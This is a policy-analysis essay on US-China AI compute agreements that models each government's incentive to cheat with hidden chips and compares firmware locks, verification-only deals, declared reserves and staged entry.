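Splitting a hidden cluster makes each site harder to spot but creates more sites to find. A single site with 100,000 H100s needs 140 megawatts, while 20 sites of 5,000 need 7 megawatts each and could pass for ordinary data centres. If each small site had a 3% chance of discovery in a year, and the risks were independent, inspectors would have a 46% chance of finding at least one. Splitting would be worthwhile only if the single large site had a higher chance of discovery than that, which seems probable given its size. But inspectors who found one small site might trace its data lines to the others. If decentralised training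 also wasted 30% of the computation, the 145-day run would take 207 days, giving inspectors more time to find the sites.

A stolen model is much easier to spread across separate groups of chips, because the copies don't have to exchange data. Each group needs only enough memory to hold the weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would just about fit on 16 H100s, and the draft treaty would leave a group of that size unmonitored.

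## How ungoverned chips change each side's incentive to cheat

A government with hidden chips still has to decide whether using them is worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie model that decision as a game between two powers that already have an AI agreement. Each can keep complying or cheat in secret. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and both race without limits.

### When complying pays better

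If both sides comply, the balance of power stays roughly as it is, and the model gives this outcome a value of 1. Three other quantities determine what cheating is worth:

- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A government with a U(W) of 2 values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or AI that nobody can control.
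- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a side wins the race if it was the first to cheat. (The D stands for "defect", the game theorist's word for cheating.)

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Complying is therefore stable if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so cheating is worth 1.35 × P(W|D). This stays below 1 as long as P(W|D) is below 0.74. A government would need to think it had almost a three in four chance of winning before cheating looked sensible.

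Aarne and Petrie's value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. They think U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for one that mainly wanted to keep what it had. They base their 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They went above 5% because the survey allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate.

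The result is very sensitive to U(W). If U(W) is 2, the threshold for P(W|D) falls to 0.56. A side whose cheating is noticed at once still has about an even chance of winning the race that follows, so there is almost no room for slow detection. Above a U(W) of about 2.2, cheating is worthwhile even if detection is instant, and better inspections can't remove the incentive. To remove it, the other side would have to make the deal more attractive, or both sides would have to believe that a race was more dangerous. At a U(W) of 2, raising P(doom) to a third brings the threshold back to 0.75.

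Aarne and Petrie also write that complying is stable whatever the cheat's odds if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). That doesn't follow from their inequality. The cheat's best case is certain victory, where P(W|D) is 1. Complying then beats cheating if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. At a U(W) of 1.5, the correct limit is 33% and the published one is 67%; at a U(W) of 5, they are 80% and 20%. The mistake is more serious for ambitious governments. With a U(W) of 5 and a P(doom) of 30%, the published rule implies that nobody would cheat, but a cheater with even odds of success would expect a payoff of 5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.75. The 0.74 and 0.56 thresholds come from the inequality itself, so they still hold.

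### What hidden chips do to the odds

The model has no variable for hidden chips, but P(W|D) can account for them. The following extension, which is not Aarne and Petrie's, assumes that a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the frontier computation the two sides do from the first day of cheating to the end of the race.

Suppose two equal countries each have 10 million H100e of governed chips, and one also has 660,000 H100e of hidden chips. It trains in secret for 12 months while the other obeys the rules and does no frontier training. After the cheating is discovered, both race for 12 months. The table compares a deal that only verifies what chips do with one that locks them, so that the victim has to wait for its chips to be unlocked.

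| Case | Cheat's computation (million H100e-months) | Rival's computation | P(W\|D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification only, so both race at once | 136 | 120 | 0.53 |
| Both sides' governed chips stay locked for 6 months | 140 | 120 | 0.54 |
| Rival stays locked for 6 months, but the cheat has bypassed its own locks | 200 | 120 | 0.62 |
| The same, for 12 months | 264 | 120 | 0.69 |
| The cheat finishes on hidden chips before anyone unlocks the rival's | 16 | 0 | 1 |

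In the first case, the hidden chips barely matter because the rival can respond with 10 million of its own. They would matter even less as they aged. At a 9% annual failure rate, about 497,000 would still work after three years. If each side's governed stock had grown 2.5-fold a year over that time, the cheater's odds would fall to 50.2%. Secret production that kept the hidden stock at 1% of the governed stock would hold the odds at 50.5%.

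But the chips wouldn't become useless in those three years. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips, which had been on sale since 2022. A side whose hidden stock is far too small to compete in an open race might still finish a dangerous model while the other side's chips are locked, as in the last case.

The lower rows also show how much depends on U(W). If it is 1.5, a side that had bypassed its own locks would need its rival's chips to stay locked for about 19 months for cheating to be worthwhile. If it is 2, about six weeks would be enough. These times are probably too long, because early computation may matter more than later computation. Aarne and Petrie warn that a lead in AI can compound, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

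### Verification against locks

Under a verification-only deal, governed chips would provide proof of what they were running but would not block anything. An owner could break the rules at any moment, but the other owner could do the same as soon as it noticed. Aarne and Petrie therefore think such a deal would probably be more stable than one enforced by locks, provided that it addressed the dangers while both sides complied.

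Ungoverned chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because both countries could switch huge numbers of them to forbidden training almost immediately. That prospect might discourage cheating. If the added danger doubled P(doom) to 0.2, the threshold in the main example would rise from 0.74 to 0.83. Still, this is an uncomfortable way to make a deal safer, since it works by making failure more dangerous.

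Locks are meant to prevent this kind of sudden collapse. A government that wanted to leave the deal would first have to make new ungoverned chips, which would take time and give others a chance to react. But a government with a hidden stock already has the chips, so the locks do little to delay it, while they still delay the side that complied.

Aarne and Petrie's worst case is a firmware flaw that lets one government unlock a very large number of governed chips at once, which would be much faster than unlocking them one at a time. That government could then refuse to sign the fix, or any other change, and become the only one not subject to the rules. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure could make locks unacceptable to major states.

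They describe one situation in which locks would be better than a verification deal. If breaking the rules for a few hours could bring decisive power or cause a disaster, the other side would have no time to respond. They don't find this situation plausible at present.

### Withheld signatures

When an update expires and one government refuses to sign the next, both sides' governed chips lock. But the loss is unequal if one side has more ungoverned compute. Suppose two countries have equal total compute, with 10% of the first country's ungoverned and 2% of the second's. After a lock, the first would have five times as much working compute as the second. Before every expiry date, it could threaten not to sign unless it received concessions, and the threat would be believable because a lock would hurt the other side more.

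At first this threat would favour the United States, because American companies' ungoverned stock was almost nine times China's at the end of 2025. China would have good reason to refuse locks until the gap shrank. If the two sides destroyed most of their declared legacy chips, the side that had hidden more would have the advantage.

Chip counts don't fully measure the loss, because one economy may need its AI chips more than the other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, raises this problem for a related design in which each country can destroy the other's compute. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage, even if nobody had done anything dangerous with AI. Withholding a signature could serve the same purpose and would be easier to reverse, so it might be more tempting.

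Strict rules make hidden chips more valuable, so a government's eagerness to sign a lower training limit is poor evidence of good faith. A government with hidden chips would also have reason to block any later attempt to loosen the rules.

### Secret extensions

Letting either government extend the current firmware on its own would remove the threat of a lockout, but it would create a way to cheat. Suppose both governments learn of a new danger and sign a stricter update. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and installs it in an isolated data centre. The chips there have a valid signature and cannot detect that the stricter update exists. They are still limited by the old rules but are otherwise outside the agreement.

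Abolishing expiry dates wouldn't solve this. A government could agree to new rules, wait for its rival to install them, and leave its own chips on the old firmware. If the chips also couldn't be rolled back to earlier firmware, the rival would be unable to reverse the update.

Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, but with only two governments that restores each side's veto. Another is to add a third power so that any two could extend the rules, but two could also join forces to extort the third.

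A second remedy is for chips to report which firmware they are running. Once a chip had confirmed the new version, rollback protection would stop it from returning to the old one. But an owner can say that some chips were lost in transit and so cannot report. If half a per cent of a stock of 20 million H100e normally went missing, a government could explain away 100,000. Aarne and Petrie note that this excuse works only if some chips really do go missing, so better record-keeping would weaken it. The two governments could also refuse to renew the missing chips' operating licences, as long as renewal required more than one signature.

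The third remedy would constrain the signing keys. Each government would keep its private key inside a secure processor that put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and kept a record of it. The processor would not sign two updates or extensions that covered the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, including how to convince each government that the other has no copy of its own key outside the processor, which looks hard.

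A cruder limit might work for two countries. The firmware could accept one 30-day extension with a single signature and require both signatures for anything longer. A country that secretly extended its chips' use would gain a month at most, and both countries would have a month to recover from a failed negotiation. None of these remedies affects chips that never check signatures.

### Washington's incentives

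Washington may expect to win a race, so it has less reason than Beijing to join a deal. Aarne and Petrie write that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still prefer an agreement, given plausible values for the other variables. But with the values in their own example, the leader would prefer to race, because racing would be worth 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the deal. To prefer the deal, Washington would have to put the risk of catastrophe above 17% or receive concessions that made the deal at least 8% more valuable to it.

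Those concessions are hard to find. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would give up the American lead in AI. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is least likely to accept the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. An agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

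A president might value a deal for other reasons. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that an AI deal with China could define the legacy of Donald Trump, who had promised to be a peacemaker. But a president can't deliver a deal alone. Friedman notes that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Beijing would have to consider whether the next president would keep signing.

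If Washington did cheat, it would have less need to hide chips. While it still had most of its legacy stock, it could most easily leave the deal openly or withhold a signature. Once that stock was gone, a secret reserve would look more attractive, and a small one would be easy to hide among so many American chips.

### Beijing's incentives

The deal should appeal more to Beijing if it believes it is losing. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about Plan A, arguing that an enforced tie would suit the side that is behind. If China had a 20% chance of winning an open race, racing would be worth 0.27 to it, far less than the 1 it would get from the agreement.

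Being behind also makes cheating less attractive. Suppose cheating first adds 15 percentage points to either side's chance of winning. The value of cheating would be 0.35 × 1.35 = 0.47 for Beijing and 0.95 × 1.35 = 1.28 for Washington. Beijing would need a U(W) above 3.2 to be tempted. The 15 points are invented, but the comparison fits badly with Plan A's scenario, in which America makes good decisions and China is the side that cheats when it benefits from doing so.

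This result could reverse if Chinese companies used the deal to catch up. Beijing's chance of winning a renewed race would then rise towards even, and cheating first might bring it close to the threshold. Beijing may also not think it is behind now, which could also reverse the result. The critique of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. One of the plan's writers conceded that China would have less reason to want the deal if it were catching up, but added that Washington would then have more.

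Chinese leaders might also dislike the agreement itself. According to Friedman, the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and might prefer weaker AI that it fully controlled even if it understood the dangers of AI. If Beijing valued the deal at 0.4 instead of 1, it would do better by cheating, which is worth 0.47.

Hidden chips would benefit Beijing more than Washington. China's declared stock is small, so each hidden chip adds proportionally more. Many smuggled chips belong to private buyers, so Beijing could claim to know nothing about them. Those buyers also have their own reasons to keep quiet, whatever Beijing wants.

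### Suspicion when nobody is cheating

The model assumes that each side knows the other has complied so far. With hidden chips, neither can be sure of this. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who will each leave to chase a hare if they suspect the others are about to do so.

To add suspicion to the model, let q be the probability one side gives to the other already cheating, let V stand for U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), and let p stand for P(W|D). If both cheat, assume that each has an even chance. Complying is then worth (1 − q) + qV(1 − p), and cheating is worth (1 − q)Vp + qV/2. Complying is better as long as:

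q < (1 − Vp) / (1 − V/2)

With V at 1.35, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, the limits are:

| Chance that the first cheat wins, P(W\|D) | Highest suspicion at which complying still pays |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 79% |
| 0.60 | 58% |
| 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.74 | about 0% |

Verification deals should fall near the top of this table, because the cheated side can respond quickly. Locks push a deal towards the bottom by slowing that response. At 0.70, a government that thought there was a one in five chance that the other side had a secret project would do better to start its own.

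Honest governments could easily arouse that much suspicion, because innocent errors could leave many of either side's chips unaccounted for. This wouldn't prove cheating, but an official planning for the worst would be unlikely to assume that the other side had hidden no chips.

Fear that the deal will collapse gives both governments another reason to hide chips. By Friedman's account, Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant. A government that expected this might keep chips in reserve purely as insurance. Its rival couldn't tell this reserve from preparation for a breakout, and would probably want insurance too.

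Discovering one secret data centre would increase suspicion, since it would suggest there were others. Aarne and Petrie think the side caught cheating could repair some of the damage by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. An honest government with an unexplained gap could make the same offer before anyone accused it.

### Waiting until most chips are governed

The two governments could reduce these dangers by delaying use of the keys. From an agreed date, factories would build the mechanism into every new AI chip, but both governments would use it only for verification until governed chips made up an agreed share of each country's compute. They would then activate the locks.

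If factories made no more ungoverned chips and none of the old ones failed, the governed share after t years would be 1 − 1/g^t, where g is the factor by which the total stock grows each year. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table also includes the 2.5-fold rate and, as a slow case, the 1.25-fold rate that Europe 2031 projects for AI's electrical power by 2031.

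| Governed share needed | Wait at 3.3-fold growth | Wait at 2.5-fold growth | Wait at 1.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 95% | 2.5 years | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 99% | 3.9 years | 5.0 years | 21 years |

Waiting increases the share of its own compute that a government loses by withholding its signature. A lockout disables half of its compute if half is governed, and nearly all of it if 95% is governed, leaving only chips that are several years old. But waiting doesn't change which side has more chips left after a lockout, so it would do little about a large hidden stock.

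The 90% share would have to apply to each country separately, because American companies buy so many chips that the world could reach it while China was still far below. If a government hid chips, its official share would also be too high. For example, if China had 11.7 million governed H100e, 1.3 million H100e of declared legacy chips and 660,000 hidden H100e, its official governed share would be 90% but its true share would be 86%.

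If the locks took effect only once a target share of chips was governed, a government that didn't want them could delay them by buying new chips slowly. A fixed start date would prevent that, but the locks might then take effect before most chips were governed. Negotiators could instead set both a target share and a last date, after which either side could leave without penalty if the other had missed the target.

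### Equal declared reserves

The two countries could instead accept that some chips will remain ungoverned and each keep the same number in a declared reserve, switched off and sealed by both governments. If the deal collapsed and the governed chips locked, the side that had been cheated could still use its reserve to respond.

Suppose each side has a reserve of R, and one has also hidden a stock of H. Counting only the computation after the collapse, and again assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share, the cheat's odds are:

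P(W|D) = (R + H) / (2R + H)

Each reserve has to be at least 54% of the hidden stock to keep these odds below 0.74. If China had hidden 660,000 H100e, each reserve would have to hold about 355,000. If it had hidden 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, each would have to hold about 860,000.

With a U(W) of 2, the reserve would have to be four times the hidden stock. If China had hidden 660,000 H100e, that would be 2.6 million, twice what China would have had to declare at the end of 2025. Making reserves equal at that size would require giving China more ungoverned chips, which Washington would never agree to. Equal reserves therefore look workable only if both governments are fairly content with the status quo, or if inspectors have already reduced the possible hidden stock.

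Even the smaller reserve would be unpopular. American companies would have to give up about 98% of their legacy chips to get down to 355,000, while China would give up about 73% of what it had declared. The reserves would also be a breakout risk, because 355,000 H100e could take about six weeks to finish a training run as large as the biggest in published estimates. Seals would at least make such a breakout obvious on its first day.

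The reserves would also age. After four or five years, the parties would have to either make new ungoverned chips for the reserves or let them fall behind. If one side had a secret factory, its hidden chips would be newer than its rival's reserve.

### Entering in stages

Friedman prefers to begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. He suggests measures such as mutual notifications, managed visits to declared civilian data centres, common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. From the start, he would also include withdrawal periods, third parties to settle disputes, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader.

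Some of the groundwork exists. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. The talks have produced reports on what AI terms mean, and negotiators would need agreed definitions before they could write an inventory of chips. Scher and colleagues also propose building up in stages to their final treaty, which is much stricter than anything Friedman recommends.

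In the model, early stages are safer because a government that breaks a promise to admit visitors gains almost no advantage in a race, so P(W|D) stays near 0.5. Each completed stage also gives the other side some evidence for lowering its estimate of q, though this evidence is imperfect because a patient cheat would comply until the stakes were higher.

A staged deal also takes time, which a government could use to hide chips before the inventory. The record of chip shipments should therefore come first, even if inspections and locks come much later. Verification in data centres could follow; Harack thinks it is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One version would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse the results without revealing secrets.

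Aarne and Petrie describe a faster route that might follow a major AI accident. Governments would pause frontier research and install restrictive chips first in data centres that ran only approved models. Research would move to the new chips gradually. Later updates would permit more kinds of work, which would give owners a reason to install them. But without forced updates, nobody could make an owner install a fix for a security flaw.

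### How far to trust the model

The payoffs in this model are crude, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several of the problems. Most governments would rather lose to a human rival than see AI destroy everyone, yet the model gives both outcomes a value of 0. If defeat were worth 0.5 instead, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61, because a failed attempt at cheating would be less bad for the cheater.

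The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes nearly the opposite assumption. It argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This argument is strong for a government that is sure its rival is already racing, but weaker inside a working agreement, where cheating creates a risk of defeat that complying might avoid. If defeat is worth −1 and P(W|D) is 0.65, a government can put the chance that its rival is cheating as high as 56%, up from 38%, and still do better by complying. Fear of defeat therefore helps a deal as long as each side mostly believes that the other is complying, but destroys it once they stop believing this.

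The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, but a government could train an AI system slightly above the limit and add very little to the risk of catastrophe. If that added risk were zero, the threshold would be 0.67. Fear of AI might not deter this kind of cheating either, because frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and each might still be tempted to go slightly over it.

Aarne and Petrie think that more realistic payoffs would probably not change their main conclusions. That seems right about the direction of each effect. But modest changes in assumptions move the threshold by more than a tenth, so the model is better for comparing different terms than for predicting whether a government will cheat.

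### The bargain that Plan A leaves open

Plan A is meant to make cheating pointless by making the deal's benefits reversible. According to 80,000 Hours, if the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches or strikes on data centres in third countries to destroy the compute that the other had built since the deal began. Neither would then gain from having used the deal to build a lead. But chips from before the deal, including hidden ones, would survive, so both countries would return to a balance of compute that they might not have measured correctly.

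The critique of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that the plan covers the destruction of compute at length but barely explains how two governments would settle a disagreement before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. A real government would want to know the procedure for such disputes before it gave its rival that much power over its economy.

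The critique adds that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because radar can show missiles in the air. The equivalent warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree, so a government might doubt that its rival would use a kill switch only against real dangers.

Friedman's objection is about who benefits. He argues that inspectors can find out whether a government has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to accept the rule while the balance of power is changing. He also thinks a rival might strike first during a false alarm if data centres are placed where it can easily destroy them. The chip supply chain depends on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so they would have their own demands.

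One Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed it. He argued that letting both countries see each other's research, backed by the threat of mutual destruction, would still be a large improvement on the present. This is a fair defence of the plan as a direction for policy, but it leaves open what happens when the two presidents fail to agree, which a negotiator would have to specify.

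Other proposals only partly address how to settle disputes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council with the United States and China as its first members, but a council of two can deadlock. Joint keys would make a deadlock harder to ignore, because the firmware expires every few months whether or not the governments have settled their dispute. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what the chips do if the firmware expires during a dispute, and each would judge any proposed rule partly by how many ungoverned chips it had, since those would keep running anyway.
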